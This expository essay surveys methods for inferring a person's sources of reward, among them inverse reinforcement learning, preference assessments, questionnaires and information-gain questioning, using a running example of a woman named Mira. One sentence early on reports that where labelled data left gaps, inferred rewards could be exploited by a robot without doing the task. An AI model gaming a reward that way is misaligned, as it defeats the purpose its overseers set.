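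The system also handled demonstrations in which the demonstrator consistently reached for the wrong place. This is a limited version of the planner that gets everything backwards. Behaviour alone can't reveal such a planner, but examples with known rewards can, because they show that reaching left means wanting the object on the right.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the inferred rewards approach the probability-weighted average of the reward functions that could explain the behaviour. This doesn't remove ambiguity in the behaviour itself. If half the people in the examples who run with a friend do it for the company and half for the exertion, the system will assign Mira half a unit of reward for each, which may not describe anyone in the data.

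The guarantee also requires the new behaviour to be of the same kind as in the examples. Where the labelled situations left gaps, the system sometimes inferred rewards that a robot could exploit without doing the task. It also needed a lot of data for the harder task. With unreliable demonstrations, only 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations per task, the robot closed about 2% of the distance.

The larger obstacle for Sotala's proposal is getting the labels. Programmers wrote the rewards in these simulations, so the rewards were known. Nobody has a collection of human lives labelled with their true sources of reward, and producing such labels is the task he wants to give the AI. Researchers could instead learn how people make mistakes by watching them play games whose payoffs the researchers set. Schwarzer and colleagues mention work that estimates a driver's skill using the knowledge that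 hitting obstacles is bad. An AI could learn Mira's typical errors in the same way, as long as she plans her evenings roughly as she plays games.

### Simpler reward functions

Simplicity becomes more useful once the AI has settled on a planner. Shehab and colleagues assume Boltzmann-rational choice and look for the simplest reward function that fits the behaviour. In one version, the simplest reward function is the one that changes least often over time. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, extending each period for as long as a single reward function can explain it, then starting a new one. They prove that this finds the fewest possible changes in a reasonable amount of computing time.

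For example, Mira may run every evening in March and row every evening in April. Her tastes could have changed every day, or only once, on the first of April, when her friend moved away. Both explanations fit the record, but the algorithm would choose the single change, as most people would.

Another version looks for the reward function built from the fewest features, but those features may not match the separate sources of reward. If company and exertion always occur together, one combined feature explains Mira's behaviour as well as two separate ones, so the algorithm has no basis for separating them. Preferring fewer features can also lead the AI to the wrong conclusion about someone who runs for five different reasons.

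### People who are still finding out what they like

The methods so far assume that Mira already knows what rewards her, even if she doesn't always choose it. But when she joins a sports centre, she doesn't know whether she will like climbing. She may go four times and then never again, and an AI that treated all four visits as evidence of enjoyment would misread her.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study what an observer can infer from someone in this position. In their example, a service recommends films to a viewer who is still trying out genres. The viewer learns how rewarding each film was after watching it, but the service sees only which films the viewer chose.

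They begin with a weak assumption about the learner. Regret here is the total reward a person would have received by choosing the best option every time, minus what they actually received:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(a_t)$$

A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. They can make many mistakes, as long as the share of their choices that are mistakes also shrinks towards zero.

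The observer can then do well at identifying the best option by simply guessing that it is whatever the person chose last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss from these guesses exceeds the learner's regret by at most 1. As Mira settles on her favourite activity, the AI comes to guess it too.

But the AI can't recover the rest of her reward function. Suppose Mira tries running on her first visit and runs on every visit after that. She has no regret if running is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, or if every activity at the centre is equally rewarding. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do well in both cases, however many visits it observes. The AI would know what to suggest on an ordinary evening, but if the running track closed, it wouldn't know whether to suggest climbing or warn her against it.

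The prospects are better if Mira's choices gradually become Boltzmann-rational. In this model she keeps an estimate of how rewarding each activity is, chooses according to the Boltzmann formula, and improves her estimates over time. Her less frequent choices now carry information, because she picks a fairly good activity more often than a bad one. The observer counts how often she has chosen each activity and works backwards:

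$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log p_t(a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} \log p_t(a')\Big)$$

Here $p_t(a)$ is the share of Mira's past choices that went to activity $a$, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of activities. The formula fixes the added constant by making the rewards sum to zero. If Mira has spent 70% of her visits running, 20% rowing and 10% climbing, and $\beta$ is 2, the estimates are about 0.53, −0.09 and −0.44. Rowing has a higher estimate than climbing, so the AI has a reason to suggest rowing when the track is closed.

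Early visits distort these shares, because Mira made them before she knew what she liked, but their influence fades as the record grows. If her own total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of visits, the AI's total error grows only slightly faster than that. Its average error therefore shrinks towards zero, as long as she keeps choosing every activity often enough. For a learner of this kind, how closely the AI's predicted probabilities can match those of her final pattern of choices is still a conjecture.

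To get this result, the AI must know $\beta$, which it would have to estimate from something other than these choices. If $\beta$ were 1, the same visits would imply reward differences between the activities that are twice as large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that the model is unrealistic about human limits, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need perfect estimates of each option's reward but would still sometimes choose worse options.

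Even so, comparing the two kinds of learner helps explain what an AI can learn from behaviour. If Mira quickly found her favourite activity and never did anything else, her behaviour would reveal only that it was her favourite. The AI learns how much she likes rowing and climbing from the evenings when she chooses them over her favourite, and its guaranteed accuracy is worst when she almost never chooses one of the activities. If it filled her calendar with runs because it had inferred that she liked running most, it would stop getting evidence about the other activities.

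## How well have reward sources been inferred from real individuals' behaviour?

Behaviour analysts avoid this problem by deliberately offering people the less popular options. They apply research on reinforcement in clinics and schools, often with people who speak little and can't easily explain what they like. For about forty years they have used short tests called preference assessments to find out which items might work as reinforcers for a particular person. This is the closest existing practice to the task that Sotala wants to give an AI.

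### Offering items and counting choices

Pace, Ivancic and colleagues (1985) studied six people in *Assessment of stimulus preference and reinforcer value with profoundly retarded individuals*, whose title uses a clinical term of the time. They repeatedly presented each person with 16 items and counted how often the person approached each one. In a second experiment, they picked an arbitrary action and gave the person a preferred or non-preferred item whenever the person performed it. An item was a reinforcer if the person then performed the action more often. This second experiment is the kind of test in a new situation that Meehl called for.

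Offering one item at a time reveals little about which items a person prefers if they accept nearly everything. If Mira accepts both tea and music on nine evenings out of ten, the AI can't tell which she likes more. In 1992, Wayne Fisher and colleagues instead presented items in pairs, so that the person had to choose. According to an overview in *Assessing Preferences for Animals in Children with Autism*, these forced choices predicted more accurately which items would work as reinforcers. They also take longer, because sixteen items make 120 pairs and a seventeenth would add 16 more.

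A person who must choose between two items will pick one even if they care for neither. Mira might pick celery over radishes every time and still not wash a dish to get celery. So after a forced choice, it is still necessary to test whether the person will perform an arbitrary action to get the item they chose.

The same overview reports that assessments identify reinforcers more reliably than caregivers' suggestions alone. Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarises research for practitioners, describes a 1988 comparison in which caregivers' opinions were a poor guide to what would motivate their clients. Other researchers repeated the comparison in 1991 with the same result, and a study limited to food and drink found that caregivers guessed wrongly even about those. Mira's family may know her better than these caregivers knew their clients, because she can correct her family when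 they get her wrong and many of the clients could not do that, but an AI should still check what her family says before relying on it.

### When a preferred item doesn't work

Behaviorist Book Club's *Current limits to reinforcer identification for some persons with profound multiple disabilities* covers a 1996 study led by Ivancic, who had worked on the original assessment. The study found that a strong preference for an item did not guarantee that the item would work as a reinforcer. The website goes further than this evidence supports when it advises practitioners to offer two items side by side ten times and treat whichever the client approaches more often as the reinforcer.

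A failed test is hard to interpret, though, because some of these clients move very little or very slowly. An item might reward them but not enough to be worth the effort of earning it. Similarly, if Mira stops going to the rowing club, an AI might conclude that rowing no longer rewards her, when she may have hurt her shoulder.

Even an item that works in one test may not work in the next. *Assessing Social Consequences for Task Completion in Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorder* describes earlier research on praise, the social reinforcer that behaviour analysts use most. The researchers praised six preschool children for tasks they had already mastered, and the praise worked as a reinforcer for only two of them. They then tried praise on a new task with four of the children, including those two, and it worked for none of them. A list of Mira's reward sources that included "praise" would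 need to specify what the praise was for.

Newman, Roscoe and Schaefer (2026), in *Generality of a Paired-Stimulus Preference Assessment*, tested this kind of transfer directly. Two people with autism chose between pictures of different social interactions. The researchers then used each person's more and less preferred interactions as rewards for a simple arbitrary action, a complex sequence of arbitrary actions, and a complex sequence useful in everyday life. The preferred interactions worked better as rewards across these tests. This shows that a preference can carry over to harder tasks, but with only two participants, the study gives little idea of how often that happens.

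The result is still encouraging for Sotala's proposal, since social contact is one of the hardest sources to measure. An AI could offer Mira a chat, a shared meal or a run together, and see which she will do chores for.

These assessments can identify which of the items offered reward a person, but they can't find a reward that nobody thought to include. In *The Effects of Quality of Reinforcement on the Resurgence of Responding*, researchers interviewed three participants and their caregivers to decide what to offer. One participant, Diego, chose among YouTube videos, board games, puzzles, conversation, colouring and LEGO, with 20 seconds to enjoy each choice. If his greatest pleasure was watching rain on a window and nobody mentioned it in the interview, no number of trials would have revealed it.

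### Inferring rewards from driving and crossing roads

Inverse reinforcement learning can use recordings of what a person does anyway, so nobody has to hand over items. Researchers have applied it to mice as well as people. In 2024, Sang Ho Lee and colleagues applied it to a driving game. People's performance in the game correlated more strongly with their self-reported impulsivity than traditional laboratory measures of impulsivity did.

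*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the recordings of those 47 drivers and added data from 52 people who played a road-crossing game. Players had 30 seconds to steer a figure to the top of a map without a car hitting it. They earned points for moving forward and for finishing early, and lost 100, 500 or 1,000 points in a collision, depending on the car's colour. Each person played 85 to 146 rounds.

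Kim and colleagues began with adversarial IRL, a standard method that trains two programs against each other. One plays the game and learns to imitate the person. The other scores each action and learns to distinguish the person's actions from the imitator's. As the imitator improves, the scores become an estimate of the person's reward function.

The standard method assumes that people take the whole future into account when they choose an action. Kim and colleagues thought it more likely that people look only a little way ahead, and that how far they look depends on the situation. Their version, SC-AIRL, trains several imitators that share one reward function but add up its rewards over different numbers of steps. For the crossing game, the numbers are 2, 3, 5 and 10. Each imitator uses a learned estimate for anything beyond that. Another network then decides how much weight each imitator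 gets in each situation:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = \sum_{h} p(h \mid s)\,\pi^{h}(a \mid s)$$

In situation $s$, the imitator that looks $h$ steps ahead takes action $a$ with probability $\pi^h(a \mid s)$ and has weight $p(h \mid s)$. Suppose a player stands at the kerb with a car approaching. An imitator that looks 2 steps ahead would walk forward with probability 0.9, and one that looks 10 steps ahead would do so with probability 0.2. If their weights are 0.7 and 0.3, SC-AIRL predicts that the player will walk forward with probability $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$.

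The researchers fitted a separate reward function to each participant, which is what an AI would have to do for Mira. This took up to 75 hours of computing per person for the crossing game. They then tested the predictions on maps and traffic that they had kept out of training:

| Method | Next action correct, crossing | Next action correct, highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
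| SC-AIRL | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying actions without inferring a reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

SC-AIRL clearly improved on the standard method, but a simpler program that only copied each person's actions beat both. The highway drivers did nothing in 79.4% of the test moments, so a program that always predicted "nothing" would have matched the best highway score without learning anything about the drivers.

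Predicting one action at a time may be an unfair test of a reward function. When the programs drove whole episodes, SC-AIRL's crash rate differed from each driver's by 17 percentage points on average, compared with about 26 for the copying program. But Kim and colleagues gave all the reward-learning programs an extra penalty for collisions during training, so the programs didn't have to work out that players avoid cars. In the crossing game, the programs also got a bonus for finishing.

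### What the inferred rewards mean

In the crossing game, the method did separate reward from behaviour in one sensible way. Kim and colleagues divided the situations into ten groups, according to whether the player was on a road and how close the cars were. The inferred reward favoured walking forward over waiting in all ten groups, but in six of them the players waited more often than they walked forward. People waited because it helped them make progress later, and the method correctly assigned the reward to progress. The researchers could tell this was correct because they had written the scoring rules.

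The same scoring rules make the results hard to apply outside the games. On the highway, drivers earned points at a rate that grew with the square of their speed, up to 144 points a second. A driver who crashed lost 200 points, which took less than 1.5 seconds to earn at top speed, and any points they could have earned in the rest of the episode. About 72% of the episodes ended in a crash. An AI that ignored the scoring rules would infer from this behaviour that the drivers hardly mind crashing real cars.

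Kim and colleagues describe the inferred reward as a summary of one person's behaviour in one environment. They don't claim that it is the person's true reward or that it would carry over to a different environment. That limit is reasonable given their aim of measuring how people differ. But an AI that plans Mira's evenings needs an estimate that still holds when her friend moves away, and this experiment doesn't test whether IRL can provide one.

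SC-AIRL could in principle learn a reward source that the researchers had not expected. Its reward function is a small neural network that scores combinations of 113 numbers describing the crossing game, including the remaining time, the nearest crosswalks and the speed of the cars. If a player enjoyed squeezing between moving cars, the network could give those moments a high reward, even though the game awards no points for them. However, nothing in the 113 numbers could represent boredom or a wish to impress the experimenter. The network also produces scores without explanations, so someone would have to examine them to work out that the player enjoys narrow escapes.

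### One reward function for many people

Other researchers have used IRL to learn what a whole group finds rewarding. In *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025), 300 people in the United States, 190 identifying as White and 110 as Latino, played a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two cooks make onion soup in neighbouring kitchens and keep separate scores. The player had a shorter walk to the onions than the other cook did. Passing an onion across a small bridge helped the other cook but used up time in a 60-second round. The players didn't know that the other cook was always a computer program.

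In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues trained one reward function for each group. When they scaled the results so that having onions in one's own pot was worth 1, the other cook having an onion was worth 0.27 in the Latino group's function and 0.08 in the White group's.

Many White players shared more than many Latino players, since the standard deviations (0.28 and 0.21) were much larger than the difference between the groups' averages. The groups also differed in gender, with women making up about 78% of the White players and 52% of the Latino players. Oliveira and colleagues note that gender and political leaning also influenced how people behaved. A group's reward function might serve as a first guess about a new person, but a weak one.

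The researchers then tested whether the learned values carried over to new situations. In all six new kitchen layouts, the function trained on Latino players assigned a higher value to sharing than the one trained on White players. The researchers also used a donation game, in which an agent with a regular salary could give money to a poorer one. They had to translate the kitchen terms for this game by hand, so that "onions in my pot" became "I have the resource" and "the other cook has an onion" became "the other agent has the resource".

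This translation largely determines what the agent does. In the donation game, the learned rewards depend only on whether each agent has any money. Suppose the first agent has 5 units and the other has none. If the first agent keeps everything, it gets a reward of 1. If it gives away 1 unit, it still gets 1 for having money, plus 0.27 because the other agent now has some. Giving doesn't reduce the first agent's reward until it is close to running out, and few people would say they feel this way about their savings. The agent with the Latino values donated more, as expected, but Oliveira and colleagues did not test whether the people in their experiment would donate in the same way. They recommend this as a next step.

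Their method weighed reward sources that the researchers had already chosen. It received 18 numbers about each moment in the kitchen, including one that recorded whether the other cook had an onion.

Google Maps has applied IRL to ordinary behaviour on a far larger scale. Rawat and Rust describe it as the largest published real-world use, with 110 million trips and a 360-million-parameter model. Google Maps used the trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the system's recommendations improved overall route quality by 16% to 24%.

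This is good evidence that IRL can learn something useful from what people do when nobody has set them a task. But the aim was to recommend routes to travellers in general. If Mira takes a longer way home because it passes her old school, a model of what most travellers like could treat her few trips among millions as noise. For an AI that serves only her, those trips are the most interesting part of the data.

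### Separating Mira's rewards from her friend's

The cooking game also leaves it unclear why a player shares an onion. The player may care about the other cook's score, or may simply enjoy handing things over. Mira's evenings raise the same question, because she may run partly for her friend's sake. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a way to separate a person's own rewards from their concern for others. They assume that the reward a person acts on has two parts:

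$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k$$

Here $r_i$ is person $i$'s own reward, $n$ is the number of people in the group, and $\lambda_i$ is how much person $i$ cares about the average reward of the others. If $\lambda_i$ is 0, the person cares only about their own reward, and if it is negative, they gain from other people's losses.

Suppose Mira's friend gets a reward of 1 from their run. Mira might enjoy the run just as much and not care about her friend's enjoyment, so that $r$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0, or she might enjoy it half as much and care about her friend's enjoyment, so that $r$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.5. The total is 1 in both cases. If staying at home is worth 0 and $\beta$ is 2, as before, the AI would give a probability of 0.88 that she goes under either explanation.

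Now suppose a cousin who dislikes running, with a reward of −1, offers to go with her. If Mira runs for her own enjoyment, the total is still 1 and she still goes with probability 0.88. If she is partly being kind, the total falls to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the probability falls to 0.5. The AI can tell the two explanations apart by watching her with different companions.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this. Watching one person in two sufficiently different groups removes much of the ambiguity. Some remains if the person cares about others, because the AI also needs to know what rewards those others. If it observes every member in two groups that differ enough, it can recover everyone's own rewards up to an added constant. In the best case, it needs only one extra person and three groups. The condition for groups to differ enough has the same form as the earlier condition for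 changing the environment, since for Mira a new companion is a change of environment.

The proof assumes that everyone knows what the others enjoy and cares equally about whoever they are with. The second assumption is doubtful for friends and family. If Mira cares about her friend's enjoyment but not her cousin's, the kind explanation predicts a 0.73 probability that she will run with her cousin. That is much closer to 0.88, so the AI would need to observe many more evenings to tell the explanations apart.

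Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their method on randomly generated games and on a version of Overcooked with antisocial cooks. They report that it recovered both the agents' own rewards and their levels of altruism. They also found that if a system confuses the two, using its estimates to design kinder behaviour can harm others. Similarly, an assistant might book Mira a month of solitary runs as a treat, when she had only ever gone running to please her friend.

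### Would the same person get the same result twice?

An estimate of what rewards Mira isn't much use if it changes every time the AI calculates it. Kim and colleagues ran the training several times on the same recordings, with different random starting points, and compared the resulting reward functions for each participant. The correlation between runs was about 0.80 for the crossing game and 0.87 for the highway. These correlations are fairly high, but all of the disagreement came from the fitting, so a small difference between Mira's inferred rewards and her friend's may also come from the fitting rather than from a real difference between them.

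Other quantities from the same model were much less stable. Kim and colleagues measured how far each driver's planning changed when another car was near, and found the measure only weakly reproducible between runs on the highway. They averaged it over three runs and compared it with scores on an impulsivity questionnaire. More impulsive drivers tended to score higher on the highway (correlation 0.29), but more impulsive players tended to score slightly lower in the crossing game (correlation −0.18, which could easily be due to chance). Kim and colleagues suggest that impulsive people shift their planning in the same direction as everyone else in each game, only further. This may explain why the two correlations have opposite signs, but it would have to be tested in another experiment.

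Similar problems affect behavioural tests in general. Kim and colleagues cite work by Zeynep Enkavi and others showing that the measurements psychologists take from laboratory tasks often correlate weakly with questionnaires and vary when the same person takes the task again. Unstable measurements are one possible reason for the weak correlations. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people and would show up again on another day. If a game and a questionnaire measure exactly the same trait, the correlation between them should be about

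$$\sqrt{\text{reliability of the game} \times \text{reliability of the questionnaire}}$$

With reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.8, two measures of the same trait would correlate at only 0.57. A weak correlation therefore doesn't prove that people describe themselves wrongly or that the game measures something else.

An AI that observes one person over many days has an advantage here, because it can average across sessions. If a single session has a reliability of 0.4, the average of ten sessions has a reliability of $10 \times 0.4 / (1 + 9 \times 0.4)$, or about 0.87. The formula applies only if errors are independent across sessions and what rewards the person does not change.

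The cooking game gives a reason to doubt that second assumption. In the second of its three rounds, the players had the long walk, and the program in the other kitchen helped half of them. In the third round, the players who had received help shared significantly more onions than they had in the first, while the others shared about as many as before. This change happened within an experiment that took about ten minutes. The difference between Latino and White players was also statistically clear only in the first round, the round Oliveira and colleagues used to train the reward functions. If the AI averaged Mira's behaviour over such changes, it would get a stable number but would not learn what the changes depended on.

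### Finding a source that nobody listed

In both the preference assessments and the IRL experiments, people carry out the first step of discovery. The assessments are better at confirming a source, because the assessor gives the person something and checks whether the person's behaviour changes. IRL covers more of a person's behaviour, but so far its successes have been in games where the researchers knew the scoring rules, or with the pooled behaviour of millions of travellers.

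The results from the crossing game suggest how an AI might notice that its account of a person's rewards is missing a source. The copying program predicted players' actions better than SC-AIRL did, so some of what people did was predictable but did not follow from the inferred rewards. An AI could collect the moments when a copying program predicts Mira's action correctly but the AI's own account of her rewards does not, and look for what they have in common.

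Such a gap can have other causes. SC-AIRL's account of how people plan may be wrong, or people may keep holding down the same key out of habit. So the AI would need to test its guess, and the older method would help. Suppose it notices that its predictions about Mira fail mainly on evenings when her route leaves the river. It could suggest walks of the same length at the same time, a few by the river and a few elsewhere, and see which she chooses. Then it could check whether she finishes her work early when that leaves time for a walk by the river. If she does, the AI has found a source that nobody listed. It could do this only if its records of her evenings included where the river is.

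## What can be learned by asking the person?

If Mira stops running when roadworks move her route away from the river, an AI could spend weeks testing which part of the old route she misses, or it could ask her. She might mention the river straight away, even if the AI's records of her evenings contain nothing about it. But she might also sincerely blame the traffic when it's the river she misses.

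### From checklists to interviews

The simplest way to ask is to give someone a list. In the 1970s, the psychologists Douglas MacPhillamy and Peter Lewinsohn developed the Pleasant Events Schedule, a list of 320 events, for research on depression. The person rates each event from 0 to 2 for how often it happened in the past month, and again for how pleasant it was or would have been. Multiplying the two ratings gives an estimate of how much enjoyment the person got from the event.

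Suppose Mira rates rowing 2 for pleasantness and 0 for frequency. The product is 0, so rowing gave her no enjoyment last month, but the AI can learn from her pleasantness rating that she might enjoy it if she had the chance. No record of her month could have shown this, because she can't choose something that isn't available. The list still covers only the events somebody thought to include, and her rating of rowing is a guess about how she would feel.

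Experience sampling reduces the guesswork by asking people about the present. A phone prompts them at random moments to report what they are doing and how they feel. In 2010, Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert used this method with 2,250 adults. People's activities explained less than 5% of the variation in each person's happiness from moment to moment, while mind wandering explained about 11%. A list of Mira's activities could therefore miss much of what makes an evening good or bad for her, such as whether she spends the run worrying about work.

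Ratings can also show how much each source contributes. Suppose Mira's average rating is 8 when she runs with her friend, 6 when she runs alone, 7 when they have coffee and 5 when she is home alone. Company adds 2 points whether or not she runs, and running adds 1 point whether or not she has company. The AI can work this out without knowing how she plans, but it must assume that her ratings are honest. If she dreaded company and always chose what she dreaded, she would make the same choices as if she loved company and chose what she loved, but her honest ratings of company would be low.

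A rating of 7 may not mean the same thing in a good week as in a bad one. Paired comparisons avoid the scale because the person only chooses which of two things they prefer, and the options can include things Mira can't do at the moment. Developers train chatbots on such judgements, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *The Nature of Preferences*, part of an online textbook on the method, Lambert questions its assumption that people have stable preferences to report. People's judgements can shift as they compare many examples in a row, and can depend on how a screen displays the options. Some behavioural economists go further and suggest that "preference" may only be a convenient summary of habits, norms, duties and legal limits. If Mira says she prefers coffee with her friend to a run alone, she may be reporting a duty to her friend rather than a pleasure.

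Open interviews let people bring up things nobody asked about. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults aloud for about two hours each. It followed a script from a research programme called the American Voices Project and made up its own follow-up questions. At one point it asked people to tell the story of their lives. Mira's answer might include the grandfather who praised her for mending things. She would never mention him on a checklist, and an AI could not observe him in her life today.

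### Choosing the next question

Mira won't put up with endless questions, so the AI should ask the ones whose answers are most likely to change what it believes. Expected information gain measures how much an answer will reduce the AI's uncertainty on average. The unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to settle which of two equally likely hypotheses is true. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use this measure to decide what kind of feedback a robot should request. For a single question $q$, it is

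$$\text{gain}(q) = \sum_{R} b(R) \sum_{c} P(c \mid R)\,\log_2 \frac{P(c \mid R)}{\sum_{R'} b(R')\,P(c \mid R')}$$

$b(R)$ is the probability the AI currently gives to reward function $R$, and $c$ is a possible answer. The fraction compares how likely that answer is if $R$ is correct with how likely it is overall.

Suppose the two earlier hypotheses, that Mira cares only about company or only about exertion, are equally likely, and her answers follow the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 2$. If the AI asks "run with your friend or stay home?", she will choose the run with probability 0.88 under both hypotheses. The fraction is 1 for either answer and its logarithm is 0, so the question yields 0 bits.

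"Coffee with your friend or run alone?" is a much better question. The probability that Mira chooses coffee is 0.88 under the company hypothesis, 0.12 under the exertion hypothesis, and 0.5 overall. With probability 0.88, she gives the answer that the true hypothesis favours, and the logarithm is $\log_2(0.88/0.5)$, or about 0.82. With probability 0.12, she gives the other answer, and the logarithm is $\log_2(0.12/0.5)$, or about −2.07. The weighted average is about 0.47 bits.

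If she chooses coffee, asking the same question again is worth 0.21 bits according to the formula, which assumes her second answer would be independent of the first. But if the AI asked again a minute later, she would probably give the same answer and the AI would learn nothing.

Questions also take time, and Jeon and colleagues point out that the AI can include this time in the calculation. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons became more informative later. An AI could similarly watch Mira for a few weeks before asking her to choose between evenings that its remaining hypotheses rank differently.

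The AI can't discover a new hypothesis from this calculation. Suppose Mira likes exertion but is afraid to run alone in the dark. An AI that considers only company and exertion would calculate that asking about coffee or a solo run would yield 0.47 bits, whether the run is at noon or in the evening. If it also considered fear of the dark, it would calculate that the evening question yields 0 bits for distinguishing company from exertion combined with that fear, and that only the noon question yields 0.47.

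An open question could reveal the missing hypothesis. If the AI asked what would make running alone more appealing, Mira might say "daylight". The AI could then add fear of the dark to its list and use the formula to choose its next question, which would be about noon. It can't calculate the value of the open question beforehand, since it can't give a probability to an answer it hasn't imagined. A reasonable rule would be to ask an open question whenever Mira keeps doing things that none of its hypotheses predicted.

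### Combining answers, choices and corrections

The AI will also learn from what Mira does between questions. She might cancel a run it has booked, move dinner an hour earlier or tell it to keep Thursdays free. Jeon and colleagues treat all such behaviour as a choice among options, some of which the person never sees listed. When someone switches a robot off, the other option was to let it carry on. To use the choice as evidence, the robot needs to know what the options were and what would have happened under each. If the pieces of evidence are independent once the reward function is known, it can multiply their probabilities:

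$$P(c_1,\dots,c_n \mid R) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp(\beta_i\, R(\psi_i(c_i)))}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_i} \exp(\beta_i\, R(\psi_i(c)))}$$

$\mathcal{C}_i$ is the set of options the person chose from in the $i$-th piece of evidence, and $\psi_i$ maps each option to the events it would lead to. Each kind of evidence can have its own $\beta_i$, since people may choose more carefully in some situations than in others.

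Suppose Mira says she would rather have coffee with her friend than run alone. As before, this makes the odds 7.4 to 1 in favour of company. The next day she cancels a solo run that the AI had booked and stays at home. If she cares only about company, running alone and staying at home are both worth 0, so she cancels with probability 0.5. If she cares only about exertion, she cancels with probability 0.12. The cancellation therefore favours company by about 4.2 to 1, which raises the overall odds to about 31 to 1.

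If Mira cancelled while half asleep, the AI might use a $\beta$ of 0.5 for that choice. The cancellation would then favour company by only 1.3 to 1, and the combined odds would be about 10 to 1. But no choice of $\beta$ would help if she had a sore knee on both days. The knee would explain both her answer and the cancellation, so the AI would be counting the same cause twice.

Instructions need more interpretation. If Mira asks the AI not to send her along the main road, it could obey by cancelling the run. But the formula compares what she said with the other things she could have said, and she could have asked it to cancel. This makes it more likely that she wants a different route. Praise needs interpretation too. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to whether it did better or worse than they expected, so Mira may thank the AI warmly for a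 mediocre evening if she had expected a terrible one.

"I run for the company" is harder to fit in because it isn't an instruction and doesn't describe a particular evening. It most closely resembles what Jeon and colleagues call a proxy reward, a reward function that someone writes with certain situations in mind. They would have the robot rely on it in those situations and stay uncertain elsewhere. If Mira was thinking of her usual evenings, her statement would reveal little about a holiday alone in the mountains.

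Researchers still use this approach. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same model to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and switching a robot off.

### A separate reward for each value

When Mira says which of two evenings she prefers, her answer depends on how sociable or tiring she thinks each would be and on how much she cares about company and exertion. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents a method that estimates these separately. It first learns a reward function for each value from comparisons of how much better one option serves that value than another. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer from an agent's behaviour how much weight the agent gives each value.

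The paper's example is a choice between two routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. Each comparison gives a number $y$ between 0 and 1:

$$y = \frac{\exp(A(\tau))}{\exp(A(\tau)) + \exp(A(\tau'))}$$

$A(\tau)$ and $A(\tau')$ are the scores of the two routes on one value. For efficiency, $y$ is about 0.57, slightly in favour of the city, and for sustainability it is 0.31, in favour of the motorway. For each value, a neural network learns a reward function that reproduces these numbers.

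The second step is to find weights that explain the routes a traveller takes. A traveller who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability scores the city route $2(-1.8) - 2.0 = -5.6$ and the motorway $2(-2.1) - 1.2 = -5.4$. They take the motorway, even though the city route is better on efficiency, the value they care about most. An AI that assumed people always follow their most important value would wrongly predict that this traveller takes the city route.

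The researchers tested the method on simulated agents. In a firefighting scenario, agents balanced professional caution against saving as many lives as possible. The method recovered their weights almost exactly. For an agent whose real weights were 0.4 and 0.6, it learned 0.401 and 0.601.

On a map of roads in Shanghai, a simulated driver gave sustainability a weight of 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The method estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. It still predicted the driver's routes correctly, because fast roads also tend to save fuel and so several sets of weights lead to the same routes. The method would have the same difficulty telling how much Mira values company and how much she values exertion, because the two usually come together.

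These experiments needed thousands of comparisons, and computer programs supplied them all. The researchers also assumed that everyone understands the values the same way. But the division of labour could be useful with real people. Mira could say which of two evenings was more sociable, and by how much, without knowing why she does what she does. The AI would then estimate from her behaviour how much sociability matters to her.

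### How well do people know what rewards them?

An AI has good reason not to rely on Mira's account of her own motives. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with plausible theories about what causes such behaviour, without having observed the real cause in themselves.

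Ben Newell and David Shanks disputed that interpretation in 2014. They argued that the shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and kept the latest pair if it seemed no worse than the earlier ones. Position would then have had no direct effect on their judgement, and they would have been right to deny it. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report accurately on what they are attending to while they do a task, even if they can't reliably explain it afterwards. On that view, the AI should ask Mira what she is thinking about during a run rather than ask her a month later why she runs.

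People can defend choices they didn't make. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. The participants noticed only about 13% of these swaps at the time. Some gave reasons that applied only to the face they had rejected, such as liking the earrings. In a later supermarket study, shoppers noticed fewer than a third of similar swaps between jams or teas.

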